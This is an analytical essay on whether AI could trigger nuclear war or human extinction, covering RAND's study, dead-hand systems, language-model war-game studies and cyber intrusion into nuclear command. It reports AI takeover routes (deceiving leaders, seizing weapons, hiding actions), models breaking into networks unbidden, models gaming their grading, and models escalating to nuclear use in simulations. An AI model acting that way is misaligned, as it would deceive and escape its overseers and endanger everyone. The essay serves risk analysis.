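RAND's report tested the most extreme version of the fear, that AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They studied nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

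They considered three ways AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used. A government could deliberately add AI to the decision chain. AI could deceive the people who decide whether to use the weapons. Or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons, most likely through computer networks and in a future when safeguards were weak.

They then asked what would happen if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's answer is that some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely spread to target directly. Even explosions over the areas with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by this route. It was less reassuring about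 engineered diseases and powerful greenhouse gases. It also considered combined threats, since a disease would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres.

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to wipe out humanity by any route. It would have to acquire the goal of causing extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such a system, perhaps even by accident, and notes that developers have already seen AI that can scheme and deceive.

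RAND's finding that AI could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons is persuasive, but extinction is a very high threshold. Skynet would not meet it, since *The Terminator* has human survivors, and Colossus does not want to kill everyone. The finding does not rule out AI causing a nuclear war.

The Existential Risk Observatory made a version of this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control by similar means could then take any action, over any length of time. The observatory also points out that RAND's full report treats deception of leaders and unauthorised control as serious risks, and calls them non-existential only because a nuclear winter would probably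 leave survivors.

The Rotterdam comparison is useful but incomplete. Germany had an army on the ground to enforce the surrender. A machine would need people or robots to do the same. The observatory suggests that the machine could hire people or manipulate their beliefs, but admits that this is speculative.

### The case that the story distracts

Even if a takeover is possible, worrying about it may be a poor use of attention. People who say so usually argue that a takeover is less likely, or further off, than a war in which people stay nominally in charge. They also argue that the more dramatic fear uses up concern and money needed to prevent such a war.

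In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) concentrate on the first claim. They argue that AI can contribute to a war by shaping the information that reaches leaders, even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or intends any harm. Leaders' judgement has known weaknesses, such as "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

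The researchers' main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. In one group, 31.6% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. In another, where the strike would kill 2 million, 27.6% still preferred it. When participants saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, because the less deadly strike now looked moderate.

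The participants had accurate casualty figures, so better information would not have solved the problem. This is a strong argument against the idea that a more reliable AI adviser would make nuclear decisions safe. However, the experiment involved no AI, and it tested members of the public rather than leaders in a crisis. It is reasonable to infer from the results that AI would make the numbing worse, but the experiment did not show this.

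Keating reached a similar view through reporting. He told Anderson that he had become less worried about AI getting control of nuclear weapons and more worried about humans using them with AI's help. Popverse's *What movies like The Terminator and Netflix's A House of Dynamite* quotes an interview in which he called the film scenario "a theoretical concern" for now. He thinks the more real concern is that the people in charge may not understand the systems that inform them.

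Biddle argues the second claim, complaining that the technology industry, politicians and the press are fixated on rogue AI while few people ask the same questions of the Department of Defense. His example is a 2026 incident in which an analyst's AI-assisted report led US forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. By contrast, he says, accounts of how a language model could end humanity remain vague. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made much the same argument in a Guardian article, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026).

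Singer also objects to the millions of dollars in grants that have gone to research on how readily AI would choose nuclear war, including studies of language models in simulated crises. He believes arms races, miscalculation and faster weapons deserve the attention instead. He thinks no leader, elected or authoritarian, would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine.

Singer's reasoning is a good argument against delegation, which is how Colossus and Skynet get their weapons. It does not apply to the Entity, which takes control of weapons without anyone's consent.

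### The reply

People who take the risk of a machine takeover seriously can point to the 2026 break-ins. Two leading companies reported that models had broken into networks without being told to. That is one of the things the story requires, so the danger is harder to call theoretical. The networks belonged to companies rather than nuclear forces, and presumably had weaker defences. But the models surprised even the people who knew them best, who were testing them at the time.

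The warnings also come from people with direct knowledge of the technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI exterminating humanity at over 10%. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned in September 2026, warning that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *'Sock puppets'* (2026), in Forbes Australia, reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at an event that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

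These warnings are judgements, and Biddle is right that they seldom explain in detail how disaster would happen. None of them depends on nuclear weapons, and they support the premise about aims and planning much more than the premises about codes and crews. Hubinger also judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), so his figure concerns systems that do not exist yet.

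Most importantly, a deceptive system would benefit from the position that worries Slovic and Lin, where AI sits between leaders and the facts. Limiting AI's role in briefing a president, or insisting on evidence that reaches the president by another route, therefore reduces both risks. Vermeer makes a similar point about AI development generally, that the practices that reduce extinction risk also reduce lesser harms that are more certain to occur.

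This weakens the claim that one fear crowds out the other. Anderson observed that AI in nuclear command is one of the few subjects on which governments have agreed on something like a rule, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi. The fear shown in films may have helped produce it. Keating's objection still applies, because requiring a human to decide does not ensure that the human has been given accurate information.

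Rendall and colleagues reject the choice between the two dangers. They argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would bring the risks of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The pressure that leads a government to automate more of its nuclear decisions could also lead it to neglect the safety of the systems it is building.

### What has changed since 2023

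The premise about aims and planning has gained the most support. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated an even chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect this within a decade. The break-ins added direct evidence that models can take harmful steps their developers did not foresee. They also make it more plausible that AI could defeat some technical barriers. As AI has spread in military analysis, so have the points where deception could begin.

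The idea that a machine could come to order a launch has not become much more plausible. The main nuclear powers have made no known move to give AI the final decision, two of them have promised not to, and crews still have to act on a launch order. The evidence on whether people could disconnect such a machine is mixed, because institutions depend on AI more than they did, but AI still depends on people for power and hardware.

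The films are still wrong about how a catastrophe would begin. Skynet suddenly becomes conscious and decides in a microsecond to exterminate humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because a system with a badly chosen objective and enough freedom to act can cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile. In the 2026 incidents, at least one model broke into a company's servers while doing its assigned work, and engineers who waited for signs of hatred would have missed them.

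## Launch decisions handed to a machine on purpose

The usual motive for handing a launch decision to a machine is fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. Such an attack is less tempting to an enemy if the missiles will launch even when the leaders are dead.

By Schelling's reasoning, handing the launch decision to a machine may also calm the leaders it protects, because they can take the time to check a warning if they are sure of retaliating.

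### The Soviet dead hand

The closest real system is the Soviet Perimeter, also called Mertvaya Ruka, or "dead hand". An interview on KPBS (2009), a US public radio station, dates it to 1984. Most popular accounts go back to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, who relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. Long extracts survive on Isegoria (2009), a blog, and in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*. Together with Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, they give this sequence:

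1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it lies semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they register one, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and no further sign of attack arrives for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order a counterattack is still alive.
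4. If the line is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The duty officer can then fire command rockets, which transmit a launch signal to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

People act at two points, when an official switches the system on and when an officer in the bunker fires the rockets. It is hard to say how much of a safeguard the officer is. Thompson pictures a soldier alone underground with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that the enemy has just destroyed his country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

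Writers disagree about whether to call this system automatic. A RAND study of inadvertent nuclear war calls it an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. The Moscow Times (2020) repeats reports that it would trigger launches automatically. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls it "semi-autonomous" because the machine hands authority to a person. Sources on both sides quote the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system. Warrior Maven quotes his description of duty officers launching the rockets, while *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes his book's description of the system as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order.

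Much of the disagreement arises because people are describing different steps. The sensing, the check on communications, the transfer of authority and the relay of the order once the rockets are up are all automatic, but the decision to fire the rockets is not.

Less is certain about Perimeter today. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, later said it was functioning and had been improved, though Warrior Maven notes that it is unclear exactly what he meant by either word. Klare cites Russian media accounts that the system now uses some form of AI. Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in January 2026, say only that it "may still be active in some form". That caution seems right, because outsiders can't tell from any of these statements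 whether anyone still staffs the bunker or what the software now does.

### Perimeter beside the doomsday machine

| | Doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| When it is on | Always | After an official switches it on in a crisis |
| What sets it off | A nuclear attack on the Soviet Union | Signs of a nuclear explosion, together with the loss of contact with the General Staff |
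| Who can stop it | Nobody, by design | The officer in the bunker, or surviving leaders whose links still work |
| What it does | Destroys life on the Earth's surface | Sends a launch order to the remaining Soviet missiles |
| Why its builders wanted it | It cost less than the arms race, and they feared that the Americans were building one | They feared that a surprise attack would kill the leadership |
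| Who knew of it | Nobody abroad, until it was too late | Few people abroad, until specialists began writing about it in the early 1990s |

The film shows how much the second and third rows matter. One stray American bomber bombs one target, and the world ends. In the same situation, Perimeter would probably have been off. If it had been on, it would have detected the explosion, found that its link to the General Staff still worked, and shut down.

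Perimeter could still fail. RAND treats a false indication from the system as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war with Russia. Several things would have to go wrong together, but that is more likely in a severe crisis, when officials are most likely to switch the system on and an enemy is most likely to be cutting communications.

In the film's best-known argument, Strangelove defines deterrence as creating in the enemy's mind the fear to attack, and protests that a secret device cannot do this. The teaching guide *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009) uses the scene to explain that a threat has no effect unless the adversary knows about it. Yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too. *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets were secretive by habit and feared the Americans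 would disable the system, but had also built it "to deter themselves".

If Perimeter was meant to stop Soviet leaders from firing too early, only they had to know about it. Strangelove's objection that a secret deterrent is useless applies if the system was meant to deter Washington. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Lowther and McGiffin, however, say the United States did learn of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

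### A proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin argued in their article that the United States might need a system of its own. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and submarine missiles take about 15. They quoted an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might allow six minutes. They expected readers to think of *Dr. Strangelove*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, and answered that "the prophetic imagery of these science fiction films is quickly becoming reality".

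Under their plan, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. They also considered three alternatives: building forces that could absorb a first strike, striking first if intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack, and putting an enemy under the same time pressure until it agreed to negotiate. They called AI's failures "numerous" and noted that a machine can master Go by playing it repeatedly, whereas nuclear war offers no such practice. They said that which option the country chose was not their primary concern.

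The two systems share a nickname but have different triggers. Perimeter waits for explosions and for silence from the capital. The American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, possibly before anything had landed and while the president was alive and reachable, so it would be exposed to false warnings in a way that Perimeter is not. The first alternative, a force that can survive a surprise attack, addresses the same fear without that risk, and it is close to what Schelling recommended in 1960. Lowther and McGiffin objected that it means accepting many American deaths before any reply, but a faster reply would save those people only if the threat of it prevented the attack.

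Critics invoked the same films. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists headlined its report *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), and *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argued against reviving the idea. Even Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected it. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that he told a Georgetown University conference that nobody in the Department of Defense was a stronger proponent of AI than he was, except in nuclear command and control. He said he had read the article and added, "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'"

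Shanahan's two reasons were that the technology was immature and that launching nuclear weapons was "the ultimate human decision". Only the first could stop applying as AI improves. He too mentioned *The Terminator*, as an example of uninformed hype.

His view is still the common one. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in 2024, writing that the need was greater than ever, but neither side in a debate on AI in nuclear command covered by Breaking Defense (2025) wanted a computer to decide on a strike. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures. He considered automated launch a grave danger but a fairly easy one to prohibit.

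### Whether automatic threats are more believable

Automated launch may be harder to prohibit if governments think they can gain from it. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Giving the launch decision to a computer that would attack even if the country were destroyed as a result might make the threat believable in the same way. Dr. Strangelove makes the same argument in the film when he calls the machine "completely credible, and convincing".

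To test this, they asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in NATO countries if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

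| Who took part | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Attitude to defying the threat | Perceived chance of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Higher | No statistically significant change | Higher |
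| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant change, at about 39% | Support fell by about nine points | No significant change |

The results for the Members of Parliament are the hardest to interpret. They became less willing to defy Russia but did not think a Russian launch was any more likely, so the steering-wheel theory does not explain their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their own estimates, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The results are consistent with either explanation.

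It also makes the threat unusually easy to believe. A real leader would have to convince a suspicious enemy that the system existed and was on, whereas participants were told this as fact. Each Member of Parliament saw both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference. In the first survey, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported defying the threat, depending on the version.

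Even so, the finding about mistakes is worrying. If people back down partly because they fear a malfunction, a leader who wants to blackmail them benefits from having a machine that looks unreliable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz contrast this use of automated launch with Perimeter, which they call fundamentally defensive. They do not recommend automated launch, but they think governments should prepare for an adversary tempted by it.

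### What a machine would choose

Perimeter follows fixed rules, whereas WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, makes its own choices and eventually chooses not to fight. Language models are the closest real equivalent to WOPR that researchers can test. According to Desmarais, in *AI on the battlefield*, American media reported in 2026 that US forces had used a language model to help with operations in Venezuela and Iran. Studies from 2024 had already found that older models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, in rare cases to nuclear use.

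In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and told only the side that had made the move.

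At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose either the step just below it or a wide nuclear campaign, and the accident rule escalated that choice to all-out war. No model made a concession, although eight of the options allowed one. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

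Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than the other models'. When games had no fixed end, it was cautious and lost all of them to the other models. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games against them, often by escalating suddenly near the end. Its behavior in the open-ended games did not predict how it would act under a deadline.

A larger study had less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision, then gave every version five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or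 attack ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Every model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

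The number of decisions in each game partly explains why nuclear use was nearly universal in one study and rare in the other. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%. That is still only half the rate Payne found. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the model versions and from the game itself, in which an opponent was attacking, territory was changing hands and one side would win.

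Neither study shows how a deployed system would behave. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and his prompts gave the leaders personalities, including one described as "unpredictable", so a model that behaved recklessly may have been portraying its assigned character. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that left out options such as asking for more information, and they had no human answers for comparison. They add that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may act differently from the bare versions they tested. An engineer who wanted an automatic launch system might also prefer fixed rules, like Perimeter's, to a model whose decisions vary between runs.

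The studies provide stronger evidence against reassuring claims than for alarming ones. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is evidence against assuming that a model which has shown restraint will continue to show it, and a real warning of attack would also impose a deadline.

### The doomsday machine and WOPR under the four tests

The doomsday machine does well on the first test, whether the fault is possible. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic mode, and two American specialists later proposed something comparable. The failure path is less accurate, since the film leaves out the official, the officer and the communications check that the Soviet Union put into the real system, apparently because its designers saw the same danger as Kubrick. As for weight, the film makes a rare arrangement look like the natural end of the arms race. No state appears to have built a machine that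 fires without anyone's consent, though the British experiments suggest why one might.

The film offers two remedies. Refusing to build the machine would work. Strangelove's complaint implies that the Soviets should have announced it, but this is a bad remedy, since Schwartz and Horowitz found that an announced machine is useful for blackmail.

*WarGames* starts from a less likely fault, because it has a computer replace the missile crews, which Shanahan ruled out. The rest of the plot is more believable. The computer keeps trying to win because that is its task, much like Payne's models, which never conceded. The film still makes this danger seem greater than the record supports, since no government has given such a system the decision to launch.

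The ending of *WarGames* misleadingly suggests that a clever enough computer would recognize that nuclear war is futile. WOPR learns this because every war in its simulations ends with both sides destroyed. Payne's games always had a winner, so his models could not learn the same lesson from them. A machine's conclusions about nuclear war depend on how its makers score the outcomes, so trusting in a cleverer computer is the wrong remedy.

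## An intruder who starts a war through a computer

In *WarGames*, the trouble starts with a teenager looking for unreleased games. His computer dials telephone numbers until a military machine answers, and he gets in with a password that its designer left behind. The film then runs together several things an intruder might do to a nuclear command system:

- send a launch order
- make an attack that is not happening appear on the warning screens
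- block or corrupt a real order
- steal information

A forged order would cause an unauthorised launch, and false signs of an attack could lead a government to launch by mistake. Blocking orders or stealing information would not launch any weapons, but either could persuade a government that it is about to lose its own.

### Forged orders

To forge an order, an intruder has to reach a channel that the crews listen to and send a message with the right codes. Blair's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a New York Times article reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a case in which outsiders might have reached the channel. In the mid-1990s, the Pentagon found a gap in its network defences that could have let hackers take over a radio transmitter in Maine that the Navy used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that a crew would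 never accept an unexpected order without checking it through a second source.

Blair learned of this from interviews with military officials and cited no document. Even if he was right in every detail, an intruder who controlled the transmitter could not have ordered a launch without codes that matched those in the crews' safes. Blair did not say whether anyone could have obtained the codes.

An intruder who reached the launch equipment of the land-based missiles might not have to fool a crew. According to Blair, these missiles fire when they receive a short stream of computer code, whatever its source. In 2010, fifty Minuteman missiles in Wyoming disappeared from their crews' monitors for nearly an hour. During that time the crews could not have fired them or seen whether someone else was trying to. A badly installed circuit card had caused the failure. President Obama ordered a wider search,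 and investigators found that internet connections at the silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have disabled the missiles but not launched them.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, considers command centres the hardest target in the system. Few links lead to them, and an attacker would need physical access to a cable in the defender's territory or a way into encrypted radio traffic.

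### Faked attacks

An intruder who fakes an attack doesn't need launch codes, because the president would supply them, but the false data still has to get past the warning staff's checks. Schneider thinks tampering with one sensor would achieve little, since software that combines data from many sensors can discard a bad reading. She worries more about the centres where the data is combined. She considers data corruption the most likely and most dangerous kind of cyberattack on a nuclear system. After a few false readings, operators who don't understand how their software works may stop trusting any of its results.

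The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a hostile program that the United States and Israel reportedly built to destroy centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that it also fed the plant's operators falsely reassuring readings. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) trace some of the concern about nuclear command to real operations of this kind, including Russian cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine. Stuxnet is good evidence that an intruder can falsify instrument readings. But it hid a real problem in one plant, whereas faking a missile attack would require fabricating signs of one across several independent systems. Schneider adds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms, especially those that a cyber weakness might have caused.

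### Blocked orders

An attacker who wanted to prevent retaliation would have to disable several different communication systems at once. Acton calls a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, because a government with enough time could find other ways to reach its forces, including ways that use no electronics. He thinks an attacker could at most hope to delay retaliation, and that the delay would probably be longer for some forces than for others.

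The United States regularly tests whether its crews receive valid orders and carry them out. These tests include simulated Minuteman launches twice a year. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* points out that officials calculate the probability that crews will receive and carry out an order separately from the reliability of the weapons. The overall chance that an order would work is therefore unknown.

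An attacker might do more lasting damage by tampering with the weapons before anyone installs them. BASIC's *Hacking UK Trident*, a security think tank's study of Britain's nuclear submarines, identifies manufacture, refits and software updates as opportunities to insert hostile code. Schneider thinks such an operation would take years and be extremely difficult. She also thinks it is the one most likely to tempt a state into a deliberate first strike, because its leaders might believe the enemy could not fire back.

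Acton warns that a government might remove the coded locks from its weapons for fear that hackers could use them to stop an authorised launch. It might also give more officers advance permission to fire. Either step would make an unauthorised launch easier, even if no hacker ever blocked an order.

### Stolen information

Spies need only read a network, without changing anything on it. Acton suggests they might look for the location of mobile missiles, which satellites cannot watch continuously. One defence is not to store the information. For example, only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows where it is, so no headquarters computer holds its position.

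The trouble starts when the victim finds the spy. Most cyberattacks require the attacker to enter a network and prepare in advance, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that the network's operators often cannot tell this preparation from spying. Acton, who cites Herbert Lin and Amy Zegart on the same difficulty, gives several reasons why it matters in a crisis:

- Experts need time to work out what a hostile program can do, and leaders may have to decide sooner.
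- Even if the program only copies files, its owner could send a more harmful one through the same gap until somebody closes it.
- The victim now knows that its defences have failed. A country that hides its missiles from satellites gets no such proof that the hiding has failed unless someone destroys them.
- The stolen information could itself help an enemy to find and destroy the missiles.

A government in this position might use its weapons before it loses them. Acton thinks this pressure would be stronger in China or Russia than in the United States, which is more confident that its forces would survive. He cites Andrew Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) on how acute such fears already are.

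The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Officials may also suspect hackers when equipment breaks down, as they did in 2010 after losing contact with the missiles in Wyoming.

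Some evidence also suggests that governments respond calmly to cyberattacks. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys, and finds that cyberattacks are not associated with more violent crises. She cites *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a study based on a war game with 580 players, to support the idea that uncertainty about cyber weapons may encourage restraint. This evidence makes a hasty response to most intrusions seem less likely, but it is weaker for an intruder in a nuclear network during a war, the case that worries Acton. The Arms Control Association describes an intelligence assessment that Russia and China were unlikely to launch a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure outside a conflict or crisis. If that is right, the most serious intrusions will come during a conflict or crisis, when leaders have the least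 time to interpret them.

### What the official studies found

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, spent 18 months on its report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), which sorted attackers into six tiers. Attackers in the bottom two tiers mostly exploit known flaws, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. Those in the top two, which included only a few countries such as the United States, China and Russia, can spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected. The board thought good defences could stop the bottom two tiers, but no defence could reliably stop the top two.

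The Defense Science Board reported that nobody had fully checked whether an intruder could break into the nuclear forces. The military regularly tested whether the weapons were reliable, but it had not assessed most of the systems from end to end against the strongest attackers. A 2007 Air Force study had covered only part of the question for land-based missiles. The board's main concern was that the weapons might fail when a president needed them, which is almost the opposite of the danger in *WarGames*.

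Five years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed security tests of weapons still in development. Its report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), found serious flaws in nearly all the systems tested between 2012 and 2017. One team of two people got into a system in an hour and took full control within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. In one test, the operators did not suspect an attack when their system went down, because it often crashed.

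Some officials responsible for the weapons said the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would. The testers and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy could spend months or years on a system, while most tests lasted days or weeks. GAO did not name the systems and kept the details for a classified briefing. The broadcaster WRAL reported that the survey included submarines and missiles, but that does not show whether any of them carried nuclear weapons.

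Readers can therefore learn a lot from the findings about how the Pentagon built weapons, but little about whether an outsider could start a nuclear war. Russian specialists disagree about their country's system. Acton quotes three who think it is too isolated to be vulnerable and another who calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat to it.

### Newer networks

In 2019, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising American NC3 would cost $77 billion over ten years, according to Klare. One purpose is to protect the system better from cyberattack, but the new equipment will also share more with conventional forces. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described nuclear command and the military's planned network for all its forces as "intertwined". A later Defense Science Board task force advised that new nuclear weapons should not be "networked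 by default", Federal News Network reported.

Schneider explains the choice with percolation theory, which deals with how much of a network can fail before the whole stops working. A network with many small points and many routes between them can lose many points and keep working. One that relies on a few large hubs is faster and easier to control, but losing a hub may cripple it. Warning of a missile attack used to depend on a few satellites that did little else. Now many more sensors contribute, so losing one matters less, but their data passes through large shared centres. An enemy might attack such a centre to win a conventional battle and also blind the nuclear warning system.

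She recommends either duplicating the centres, which is expensive, or defending them especially well, which is cheaper but less certain to work. The military has not settled the question. In July 2025, the Air Force's 341st Missile Wing listed NC3's vulnerability to cyberattack as a research topic in Air University's *Cyber Warfare and Nuclear Stability* (2025).

### The teenager and his rivals

| Intruder | Main advantage | Main obstacle | Most plausible role |
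|---|---|---|---|
| Lone outsider | Free tools and plenty of time | No codes, physical access or inside knowledge | Breaking into a connected network, and perhaps passing for a state |
| State | Money, spies and years to prepare | Little reason to want a launch | Spying, corrupting data or blocking orders |
| Supplier | Handles parts and software before the military does | May not know where a part will end up | Planting a flaw that someone uses later |
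| Insider | Passwords, physical access and knowledge of routine | Other people hold some of the codes and must also act | Opening a closed system to someone else |

The states most capable of forging a launch order have little reason to do it. Acton thinks it unlikely that any state would try to detonate another's weapons. A terrorist group might want to, but he doubts that one could acquire the means.

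Suppliers and insiders are dangerous mainly because a state can use them. In the late 1970s, Soviet spies began bugging typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union. Sixteen machines transmitted every keystroke, and the Defense Science Board says the United States found out only through a tip from a foreign intelligence service. The board also found counterfeit parts throughout military systems. Even a loyal insider can be a risk. In 2008, an infected flash drive compromised classified Pentagon networks, so keeping a network off the internet does not guarantee its safety. GAO describes one weapon that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or outsiders who could get near it.

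### What the film got right

The film was arguably right about the break-in. The designers of its computer never expected a schoolboy to call, just as the Pentagon did not expect teenage intruders in 1998. Schneider credits the film with prompting President Reagan to order the Pentagon's first study of its cyber weaknesses. Yet officials and experts told GAO that the Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of its weapons until about 2014. Some officials still believed their systems were safe because they were not directly connected to the internet, but attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers. The film's password is also believable, since several test teams got into weapons software by looking up default passwords that nobody had changed.

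The film is much less accurate about what follows, because its intruder reaches the warning screens and then the missiles through a single telephone line. A real intruder would have to overcome separate obstacles to reach each.

AI tools that find software flaws probably make a skilled outsider more capable than he was in 1983. The ability to discover new flaws separates the board's middle tiers from the bottom ones, and it used to require money and expertise. The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test suggest software can now do some of this work. Defenders can use the same tools, but they also have to repair the flaws they find. Officials on one weapons programme told GAO they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, although fully testing one could take months. In another case, a programme had fixed only one of twenty known flaws. If AI speeds up the search for flaws but not the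 repairs, attackers will gain more from it than defenders.

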